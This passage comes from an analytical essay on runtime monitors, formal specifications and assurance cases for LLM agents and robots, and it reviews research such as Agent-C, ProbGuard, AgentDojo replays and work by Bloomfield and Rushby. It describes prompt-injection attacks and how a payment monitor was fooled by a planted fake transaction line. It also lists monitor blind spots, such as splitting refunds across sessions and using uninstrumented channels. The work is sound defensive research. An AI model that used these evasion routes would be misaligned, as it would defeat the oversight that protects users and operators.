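There were also only 17 malicious tasks in each domain. Even if independent judges had found no harm in 17 randomly chosen attacks, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 16%, at 95% confidence. Agent-C's results are still valuable, because without it Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in only 24% of the malicious retail tasks, even though its instructions contained the policy.

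### Forecasting violations

Agent-C and AgentSpec check an agent's next call, which is sometimes too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the agent turns on the stove and then goes to fetch a parcel, it breaks no rule for ten minutes, and by then it may be too far away to prevent a violation.

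ProbGuard, originally called Pro2Guard, learns a Markov model from recorded runs. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is a state. The program counts how often one state follows another. In one of its models, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, which gives a probability of 16.8%. ProbGuard also adds a small amount to the count of every possible transition, so that a rare event missing from the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero.

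During a run, the monitor calculates from the agent's current state the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 90%, and the probability is 97% after two minutes outside the kitchen and 85% after six, the monitor intervenes at six minutes, with four minutes left.

In household tests, prompting the model again after an alarm reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, while the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. Halting the agent under the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than when the model was prompted again. In driving tests, warnings came up to 15.8 seconds before a violation at a threshold that caused no false alarms, though a typical warning may be much shorter. The forecasts depend on the recorded runs, so developers who replace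 the agent's language model need to collect new runs.

### Contracts and combined checks

A monitor for a refund limit may report a violation because the agent ignored the limit or because the service that supplies the limit sent an invalid one. ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, distinguishes these cases with contracts. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's environment, such as that the service supplies valid limits, and a guarantee that the agent must keep as long as the assumption holds. A tool turns both into automata, which can block calls during a session or evaluate a recording afterwards. The tool also checks the contracts for conflicts, which can go unnoticed with separate monitors.

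ContrAgent's logic applies to sessions that end, which makes some otherwise unmonitorable requirements decidable. For example, "every complaint eventually gets a reply" has the same form as the rule about the hospital lift. The verdict stays open during the session, but if the session ends with a complaint unanswered, the contract has failed. This helps with grading, but it comes too late to block any calls.

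On four benchmarks, Xiao and colleagues report results competitive with those of judge models and other safeguards, with far less delay per call because the check doesn't use a model. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, a company, and the comparison needs independent replication.

Some requirements combine place, time and the meaning of text. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, give the example of an agent that organises medical evacuation flights in a war. It makes four calls:

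1. It requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft.
2. It plans a route across the front line, which is lawful for a protected flight.
3. It amends the list of what the aircraft carries. The category still reads "cargo", but the free-text description mentions ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

Each call is acceptable by itself, but together they misuse the medical marking. Refusing the fourth call requires recording the marking, tracking the route and interpreting the description, so the system runs three monitors on the same trace and combines their verdicts. It tries each call on a copy of the simulated world first, so a refused call leaves the original unchanged.

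In their simulations, the three monitors together stopped every attack without a false alarm, while any one or two of them let a substantial share of attacks through. Four in five of the refused runs still reached a permitted outcome. The researchers devised the scenarios themselves, so the results show only that the three monitors complement one another in principle.

### Replaying known attacks through a formal monitor

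In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied one formal monitor to attacks that others had recorded, whereas developers usually test a safeguard on their own rules and scenarios. The two main collections were AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo contains prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent reads, such as an email. STAC contains chains of harmless-looking tool calls that end in a harmful one.

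Five general rules require an agent to have prior approval before it destroys something, disables a protection, moves money, sends data out or operates a device. The monitor flagged 71.8% of the 483 STAC chains and 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%.

If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, these rates would give about 7 correct alarms and 290 false ones per 1,000 runs. Kekatos and colleagues accept that the rules are suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for blocking calls.

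The rules perform poorly because the recordings contain almost no approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and has no chance to approve anything. A rule that payments need approval therefore flags every payment, which a simple keyword filter could do. In τ-bench, the customer takes part throughout, and 52.5% of the recorded runs contain an explicit permission before a call that changes data. The rules could distinguish approved from unapproved actions there, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks to test them on.

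Suppose an agent reads an invoice, looks up past transactions and pays a supplier. In an attacked run, it makes the same three calls but takes the account number from a sentence planted in an email. The researchers wrote a rule that checks the history and flags a payment only if the account has not appeared before as the sender or recipient of a transaction. Compared with flagging every payment, this rule reduced false alarms in the banking tasks from 11 to 6 in 25 harmless runs, but it also lowered the detection rate from 79.2% to 70.0%.

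An attacker can exploit that rule by planting a line that looks like a past transaction. When the researchers added such a line to the 403 attacks the rule had flagged, the rule missed 94% of them. They fixed this by accepting an account number only if it was returned by a lookup that the agent itself had made. The planted lines then had no effect, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. An attacker who controls the transaction database could still defeat the rule.

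The five general rules triggered an alarm before the harmful call in 52.4% of successful AgentDojo attacks and at the call itself in another 17.7%. A monitor that enforced the rules could have intervened in both cases, but nobody reran the agents to see what they would have done after an intervention.

### Meaning, accumulation and hidden channels

Many harms lie entirely in the text. The same rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe runs in R-Judge, a third collection, because most of its cases concern harms such as bad advice or leaked secrets, which can occur in an ordinary *send message* call. Detecting them requires interpreting the message, which in practice means using another language model.

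Such judges make mistakes too. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, the judge model DynaGuard raised Qwen3-32B's conformance in ordinary retail tasks from 38% to 77%, but reduced the share of tasks completed within the policy from 25.5% to 9.6%. In the malicious retail tasks, the agent did harm in 20% of runs with the judge and 14% without it, though the sample is too small to conclude that the judge increased harm. A formal monitor that relies on a judge to detect an event, such as "the customer agreed", can be wrong when the judge is.

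Individually harmless steps can also add up to harm that no rule covers. If refunds over $100 need a manager's approval, an agent can issue twelve refunds of $90 and pay out $1,080 without approval. A monitor that keeps a running total for the session would catch this, but only if its designers anticipated the problem, and it would miss refunds spread over twelve sessions with separate monitors.

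Finally, a monitor records only actions that pass through the channels engineers have instrumented. When an agent runs a program, the monitor may receive a single event even if the program deletes files, opens network connections and starts other programs. AgentSpec examines the program's source code first, but Wang and colleagues call this only an initial safeguard.

### Specifications written by language models

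Most organisations write their policies in ordinary prose, and few employ anyone who can write temporal logic. Language models can translate these policies into temporal logic and, unlike NASA's FRET, don't require them to be in restricted English.

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules from a few examples, then tested the rules on new cases. The rules caught 87.3% of risky programs and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, the paper's summary gives a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%, which would mean the rules missed 29% of hazards. But its results table lists 95.6% as the share of hazardous cases that the rules stopped, which would mean they missed only about 4%.

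Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into a specification for Agent-C. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the generated and handwritten specifications both gave 100% conformance and 42.1% task completion. The generated one tended to include unnecessary checks. However, the researchers tested it only on ordinary customers, and a missing condition, like the one about whose gift card receives the refund, would matter mainly when somebody tried to exploit it.

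Ferrando argues that language models may propose specifications and predict likely events, but that "monitor synthesis and enforcement must remain formal". A formal generator preserves the meaning of the specification, so a person looking for the model's mistakes has to check only a few lines of logic. If a language model wrote the monitor directly, they would have to check its code too. AgentSpec doesn't fully follow this principle, because its language model also writes the Python functions that check whether a condition holds.

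Ferrando's proposed division of labour is sensible, but it leaves the hardest step, noticing what a formula omits, to human reviewers. They can make this easier by running each generated specification on traces whose correct verdict they already know, including some in which a customer tries to cheat.

Ferrando is too optimistic about predictions. He writes that correctness is never compromised, because a monitor can discard unreliable predictions and return to ordinary checking. That works only if the monitor can recognise an unreliable prediction. If a model wrongly forecasts a collision and the monitor stops a robot in front of an emergency exit, returning to ordinary checking afterwards doesn't undo the stop.

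## Arguing that a monitored AI system is dependable enough

Before a hospital lets a delivery robot into its corridors, somebody has to decide whether the tests, proofs and monitors together make it safe enough. Engineers give the grounds for that decision in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In Bloomfield and Rushby's description, claims state properties of the system or its surroundings, and evidence is what people have observed, measured or tested. The argument connects each claim to smaller claims or directly to evidence, and all of them support one top claim.

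### A small assurance case for the delivery robot

Suppose a neural network steers the robot, and a separate monitor running simple, conventional software brakes the robot whenever the laser scanner reports a person within one metre. The top-level claim is that the robot will hit a person at most once in 100,000 operating hours when it travels this hospital's corridors at 0.8 metres a second or less.

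| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The network fails to stop for a person in at most one encounter in 1,000 | 3,000 recorded encounters without a failure, by the 3/t rule |
| Braking at one metre is early enough | The stopping calculation, and braking tests on the hospital's own floors |
| The scanner reports everyone within one metre | Trials with people standing, sitting, lying down and half hidden, and near glass doors |
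| The monitor's code follows its specification | A machine-checked proof, such as CopilotVerifier produces |
| An alarm always stops the robot | Tests in which engineers freeze the steering computer and time the stop |
| Conditions stay as the engineers assumed | Measurements during use |

The argument is that if the network fails to stop the robot for a person, the scanner reports the person, the monitor raises an alarm and the brakes stop the robot in time. All three claims must be true, so strong evidence for one can't make up for weak evidence for another.

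Writing the case down exposes gaps, such as the stopping calculation's assumption that the person stands still. If somebody walks towards the robot at one metre a second, the monitor would have to trigger the brakes at about 2.8 metres. The engineers can brake at that distance or limit the top claim to people who aren't approaching, but the narrower claim would be hard to defend in a hospital.

The proof about the monitor's code is also limited, because it shows only that the code does what the specification requires. Scott and colleagues call this verification and distinguish it from validation, which means showing that the specification enforces what people intended. Bloomfield and Rushby want the same care with all evidence. For example, the statement "We carried out penetration tests to this standard" reports an activity, and the case still needs grounds for the useful claim that certain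 faults are absent.

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no credible new information should be able to overturn the case as a whole, and that its argument should have no gaps apart from doubts that it lists and shows to be negligible. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects that nobody can meet this standard for a machine in an open world. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the argument can still be complete if it names the parts that people don't fully understand, which engineers can then monitor or openly accept as a risk. That seems right as advice on writing a case, but naming a doubt doesn't make it small, and it is hard to quantify the doubt that visitors may do something nobody has thought of.

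The claim about unchanged conditions needs evidence from the robot in operation, which safety performance indicators can supply. These are measurements with a threshold beyond which a claim in the case becomes doubtful. Suppose the logs show that the monitor had to step in 20 times in 1,000 encounters. Nobody has been hurt, but the claim about the network is false, and the top claim has lost part of its support. The cause may be a dirty scanner if only one robot has this problem, but if they all do, the case itself is wrong.

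### Why two failure rates can't simply be multiplied

How much the monitor reduces collisions depends on how often it misses people when the network fails. Suppose tests show that the monitor misses one person in 100, and the network fails in one encounter in 1,000. If the monitor misses people no more often when the network fails than at other times, the robot hits somebody in at most one encounter in 100,000. That rate just meets the target if somebody gets in the robot's way once an hour. In the worst case, the monitor misses the person every time the network fails, so it prevents no collisions and the robot hits somebody in one encounter in 1,000.

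The best-known evidence is Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 separately written versions of one program, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). According to Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, the versions were extremely reliable individually but failed together too often to be independent. In a passage quoted by the embedded systems writer Ganssle, Knight and Leveson reject the independence model at the 99% confidence level, but only for the problem they had set.

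A majority vote among such programs may still help. What the experiment rules out is calculating how much it helps from the individual failure rates alone. Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, gives the missing term, from a model by Littlewood and Miller:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A and θ_B stand for how difficult a given input is for each program, and the covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both.

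Suppose 1% of the robot's encounters are hard, perhaps because a trolley half hides the person. The network fails in 10% of the hard encounters and in none of the easy ones, or one in 1,000 overall. The monitor misses the person in half of the hard encounters and in about 0.5% of the easy ones, or about one in 100 overall. Even if the two fail independently within the hard encounters, they fail together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005 of all encounters, or one in 2,000. That is 50 times the one in 100,000 obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

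Rushby notes that the covariance is hard to estimate. Measuring the joint failure rate directly would avoid the need to estimate it, but showing a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 encounters without a collision. The multiplication was meant to make such a long test unnecessary.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes new experiments with many versions of a program, now that language models have made programs cheap to write. But cost was never the only obstacle. Versions from one model share its training, so they may well have more mistakes in common than versions written by 27 separate programmers.

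### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, multiply the main system's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, instead of by the monitor's failure rate. This calculation doesn't require the main system and the monitor to fail independently.

In *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby calls software "perfect" if it will never fail in operation, however long it runs. Failing means violating the critical claims in the assurance case, so code that faithfully follows a mistaken specification isn't perfect. Unlike a large neural network, a monitor with a few lines of logic has a realistic chance of being perfect, and people can become more confident that it is by analysing its code.

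The reasoning for the robot goes as follows:

1. The robot hits somebody only if the network and the monitor fail in the same encounter.
2. A perfect monitor never fails, so a collision requires that the network fails and the monitor is imperfect.
3. Perfection is a fixed property of the monitor. Hard encounters may make the network fail, but they can't turn a perfect monitor into an imperfect one. If the network's failure rate is known, finding out whether the monitor is perfect wouldn't change it.
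4. The probability that the network fails and the monitor is imperfect is therefore the product of the two probabilities.

In symbols,

P(collision) ≤ P(network fails) × P(monitor is imperfect).

If a network fails once in 1,000 encounters and there is a 1 in 100 chance that its monitor is imperfect, the upper limit is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. The true figure may be lower, because the calculation assumes that an imperfect monitor fails every time the network does.

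The "one in 100" is now the probability the assessors give to the monitor ever missing a person, rather than how often it misses one. The result is therefore an average over two very different outcomes. Suppose a group of hospitals runs enough robots for 10,000 encounters a day, and the network fails in about ten of them. There is a 99% chance that the monitor catches every one of those failures for as long as the robots run, and a 1% chance that it has a flaw that all the robots share, which in the worst case leads to ten collisions a day. The average is then one collision every ten days, a rate that may not match either outcome.

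### What the result assumes

The most important assumption is that the monitor's inputs are sound. Suppose the network and the monitor use the same scanner, and a tenth of the network's failures happen because the scanner hasn't detected the person. Even a flawless monitor would miss these failures, which cause 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 collisions per encounter, or one in 10,000. Proving more about the monitor's code can't lower this rate. Adding the limit of one in 100,000 for all other failures gives 0.00011 collisions per encounter. At one encounter an hour, that is a collision every 9,100 hours, so the robot misses its target by a factor of 11.

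If the engineers counted the scanner as part of the monitor, they could hardly be 99% confident that the monitor is perfect, since every scanner misses something eventually. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore allow very strong claims only for "assuredly guarded" systems, whose guards use no AI to perceive the world or to act on it. The drone confined to its airspace qualifies, but a self-driving car whose guard relies on learned perception doesn't. A monitor for an online shop's refunds may also qualify, because it can read the order's owner from the shop's database.

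The monitor must also be able to make the system safe. Even perfect software can't do this if the brakes are too weak, and Cruise's taxi had no single action that was safe after every collision. The limit also covers only missed dangers, not unnecessary braking, so a monitor that kept the brakes on all day would be perfect by this measure.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, explain that the product of the two probabilities holds at the "aleatory" level, where the probabilities are known and only chance events are uncertain. In practice, assessors only have beliefs about the probabilities, and Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, note that these beliefs won't be independent. Suppose the robot's manufacturer is equally likely to be careful or careless.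 If it is careful, the network fails in 0.02% of encounters and the monitor has a 0.2% chance of being imperfect. If it is careless, the figures are 0.18% and 1.8%. The averages are still one in 1,000 and one in 100, and multiplying them gives one in 100,000, but the average of the two products is 0.0000164, or about one in 61,000.

Justifying "one in 100" at all is a bigger problem than an error of that size. Testing can show that a monitor rarely fails, but not that it never will. CopilotVerifier found mistakes in Copilot, which suggests caution about placing 99% confidence in an unchecked generated monitor. The result is still valuable because it replaces a covariance that can't be measured with a question that engineers can at least collect evidence on.

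### Building confidence in stages

Whether a system is dependable enough is partly for the public to judge. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, on Germany's roughly 3,200 road deaths a year. He thought that even 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Driverless cars may therefore have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend "bootstrapping", in which engineers gather enough evidence to justify a system's first period of use, then use its operating record to justify the next. If they are already about 95% confident that a system has no faults, and it then runs for n hours without a failure, it will probably run for another 10n hours without one. A hospital planning 50,000 hours of use in the first year could therefore begin after about 5,000 hours of testing without a failure. A first year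 without failures would then support a larger fleet in the second.

Koopman rejects bootstrapping on test results alone, but accepts it when it starts from justified confidence. He also observes that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical because the risk starts out tolerable and then falls.

The initial 95% is hard to justify for AI. For conventional software, it comes from understanding the design, and nobody understands a trained network that well. The method could work for a simple monitor, or for a robot whose safety depends on one. The method also assumes that the future resembles the past, so the argument has to be made again each time the network is retrained.

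### The dependability perspective

Testing can't demonstrate very low failure rates, so conventional assurance also relies on near-complete knowledge of how a system works. Bloomfield and Rushby argue for monitoring because they consider such knowledge infeasible for learned components. They want engineers to trust these components as little as possible and to rely on simpler guards, an approach they call the dependability perspective. The "trustworthiness" perspective instead claims assurance for the learned component itself, based on careful training, testing and internal safeguards. Many designs combine the two.

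The preferred design borrows layers of protection from nuclear power stations and adds a way for the robot to recognise which of several narrow situations it is in, such as an empty corridor or a crowded lobby, and use a guard made for that situation. The robot must recognise the situation dependably, or it will apply the empty-corridor rules in the lobby.

Changing the task can be more effective than adding guards. A driverless shuttle on a closed track doesn't need a neural network to find pedestrians. A hospital could similarly send its robots through service corridors that visitors can't enter.

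Perception is still the weak point, as Bloomfield and Rushby admit. Their position is convincing where a conventional sensor can measure the danger, but elsewhere they mostly identify problems researchers still have to solve.

### Four aims for research

Bloomfield and Rushby name four urgent research topics. They don't set a test for success, but it is possible to suggest one for each.

**Hazard analysis.** In one established method, analysts ask what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. For AI, they may also have to ask what would happen if it were a lie, biased or offensive. They also have to consider more than the machine itself, because systems that use language become deeply involved in people's work. Jatho and colleagues applied a broader method to a prescription-monitoring system and a face-recognition system, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. A method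 would be successful if analysts used it to list hazards before release and later incidents revealed almost no others. Researchers could test a method on past designs, by asking analysts who haven't heard of the Cruise accident whether moving off after a collision could be dangerous.

In a layered architecture with runtime verification, monitors should be able to have monitors of their own, down to one that engineers can assure by conventional means. The design should also cover the people around the machine and what happens after a failure. It would succeed if the machine's layers, in ordinary use, failed together less often than a limit its builders had published in advance. The machine would also have to avoid stopping needlessly so often that staff switch a layer off.

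**Assured perception.** A guard needs accurate information about its surroundings, but not detailed information. The hospital robot might be required to miss at most one person in 100,000 under stated lighting and at stated distances. To show this, it would have to detect about 300,000 people without a miss, checked against an independent record of who was there. The result should also hold in a second hospital that supplied no training data.

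Bloomfield and Rushby include **the basis of emergent behaviour, language, intelligence and shared intentionality** as a topic because they think guards may prove inadequate for advanced general-purpose AI. Shared intentionality is the human ability to form a team with common goals and plans. This topic is the furthest from engineering, so success is hard to define. A useful theory would at least have to predict an unwanted behaviour in a new system before anyone observes it, in enough detail for engineers to build a guard against it.

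### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious programme with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it doesn't.

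Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals "speculative" because they consider it infeasible at present to assure that learned components are free of faults. Zheng and colleagues likewise see severe problems of scale and specification in applying formal verification directly to large models. As with any proof, the guarantee depends on how accurately the underlying model represents the robot and its surroundings. Modelling everything visitors may do is unmanageable, even if modelling the robot's brakes is not.

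Defenders can answer part of this objection. A verifier doesn't have to analyse the network if it checks each proposed plan before the machine carries it out, as the Black-Box Simplex architecture does. The programme then looks much like Bloomfield and Rushby's guards, which also need a model of the world. The two sides still disagree about how much of the world anyone can model accurately enough. Engineers can already do this for a drone's airspace, but the sceptics have the better case so far on open-ended tasks.

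A convincing success would be a proven limit for a useful machine working among people who aren't following a script, and enough use to test that limit. The developers should also report every event that the world model had excluded, even if nobody was hurt.

### An agenda for systems with foundation models

Zheng and colleagues (2026) take a middle course for robots and vehicles that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. They want to assure the whole system without making the model its trusted core. Their "assurance stack" combines three kinds of work with a Simplex architecture that operates while the machine runs:

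- **Construction.** The foundation model helps to build an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and uncertainties that other software can check. It doesn't control the machine directly.
- **Testing.** Engineers test the system against formal specifications. The tests reveal how it fails and help to set the monitor's alarm thresholds.
- **Verification.** Engineers prove properties of the parts that are simple enough, and generate monitors from those properties. When a test contradicts an assumption, they revise it.

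Foundation models may also draft specifications and tests, but other tools have to check the drafts for problems such as contradictions or missing links to the system's requirements. This extends Ferrando's division of labour from monitors to all of development.

The agenda from Zheng and colleagues is a plan without experimental results, and its hardest problem may be combining the evidence, because test results are statistical, proofs depend on assumptions, and a monitor covers only what it can observe. The agenda would succeed if evidence about a system's parts could be used to predict the whole system's failure rate, and later use confirmed the prediction. Zheng and colleagues also want certification to continue throughout a system's life. A fair test of this would be for one team to retrain the model and repeat only the checks that the agenda calls for, and for a second team to then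 repeat every check. The agenda would pass if the second team found no problems that the first had missed.

### What standards and law accept

Standards for conventional safety-critical software largely concern how engineers develop it. In civil aviation, DO-178C sets objectives for tracing requirements through to code, for reviews and for tests, and these become stricter the more harm a failure could cause. Its companion DO-333 gives guidance on using formal methods as evidence. This approach suits a generated monitor, whose code traces back to a specification, but not a neural network, whose individual weights nobody derived from requirements.

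The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has therefore published separate guidance on machine learning. According to Schirmer and colleagues, the guidance combines safety assessment, controls on the learning process and explanations of the system's behaviour. Because these can't fully establish safety, it also calls for measures to reduce the remaining risk, such as monitoring a learned component's inputs and outputs. ASTM F3269 allows a similar arrangement for aircraft. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint document for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324.

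ISO 26262 covers hazards in cars caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. It lets engineers split a strict safety requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, so a monitor can be held to the strictest grade while the function it guards has no grade. The engineers have to show that no common cause can disable both, and a scanner shared by the two parts would weaken that case.

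A camera-based perception system can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Bloomfield and Rushby note that this work relies on experiments that are often massive but still incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts the approach of ISO 21448 and the functional safety standard ISO 26262 to AI in road vehicles. UL 4600 calls for a safety case for the whole autonomous product and has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators.

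The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk to make the systems record events automatically, design them so that people can oversee and stop them, and collect data on their performance after sale. Organisations that use the systems must monitor their operation. The recorded events form a trace, as runtime verification uses the term, but the Act doesn't require anyone to check it against a formal specification. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

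Bloomfield and Rushby would rather have regulators set goals and demand assurance cases than rely on the EU's codes of practice, especially for systems with a specific function. They argue that other industries moved in this direction after learning that assurance has to address the hazards of the particular system and its surroundings. Such assurance is expensive, and for the most critical aircraft software it typically costs more than development.

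Somebody also has to judge the finished assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby favour scrutiny inside the companies that build AI, combined with public disclosure. They cite the precedent of American aviation, where the regulator relies on designated engineers within the industry because those engineers know the product best. They concede that this leaves the regulator open to capture by the industry, as happened with MCAS, the flight-control software in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A hospital that receives an assurance case from a robot's manufacturer should therefore pay somebody else to look for flaws in it.
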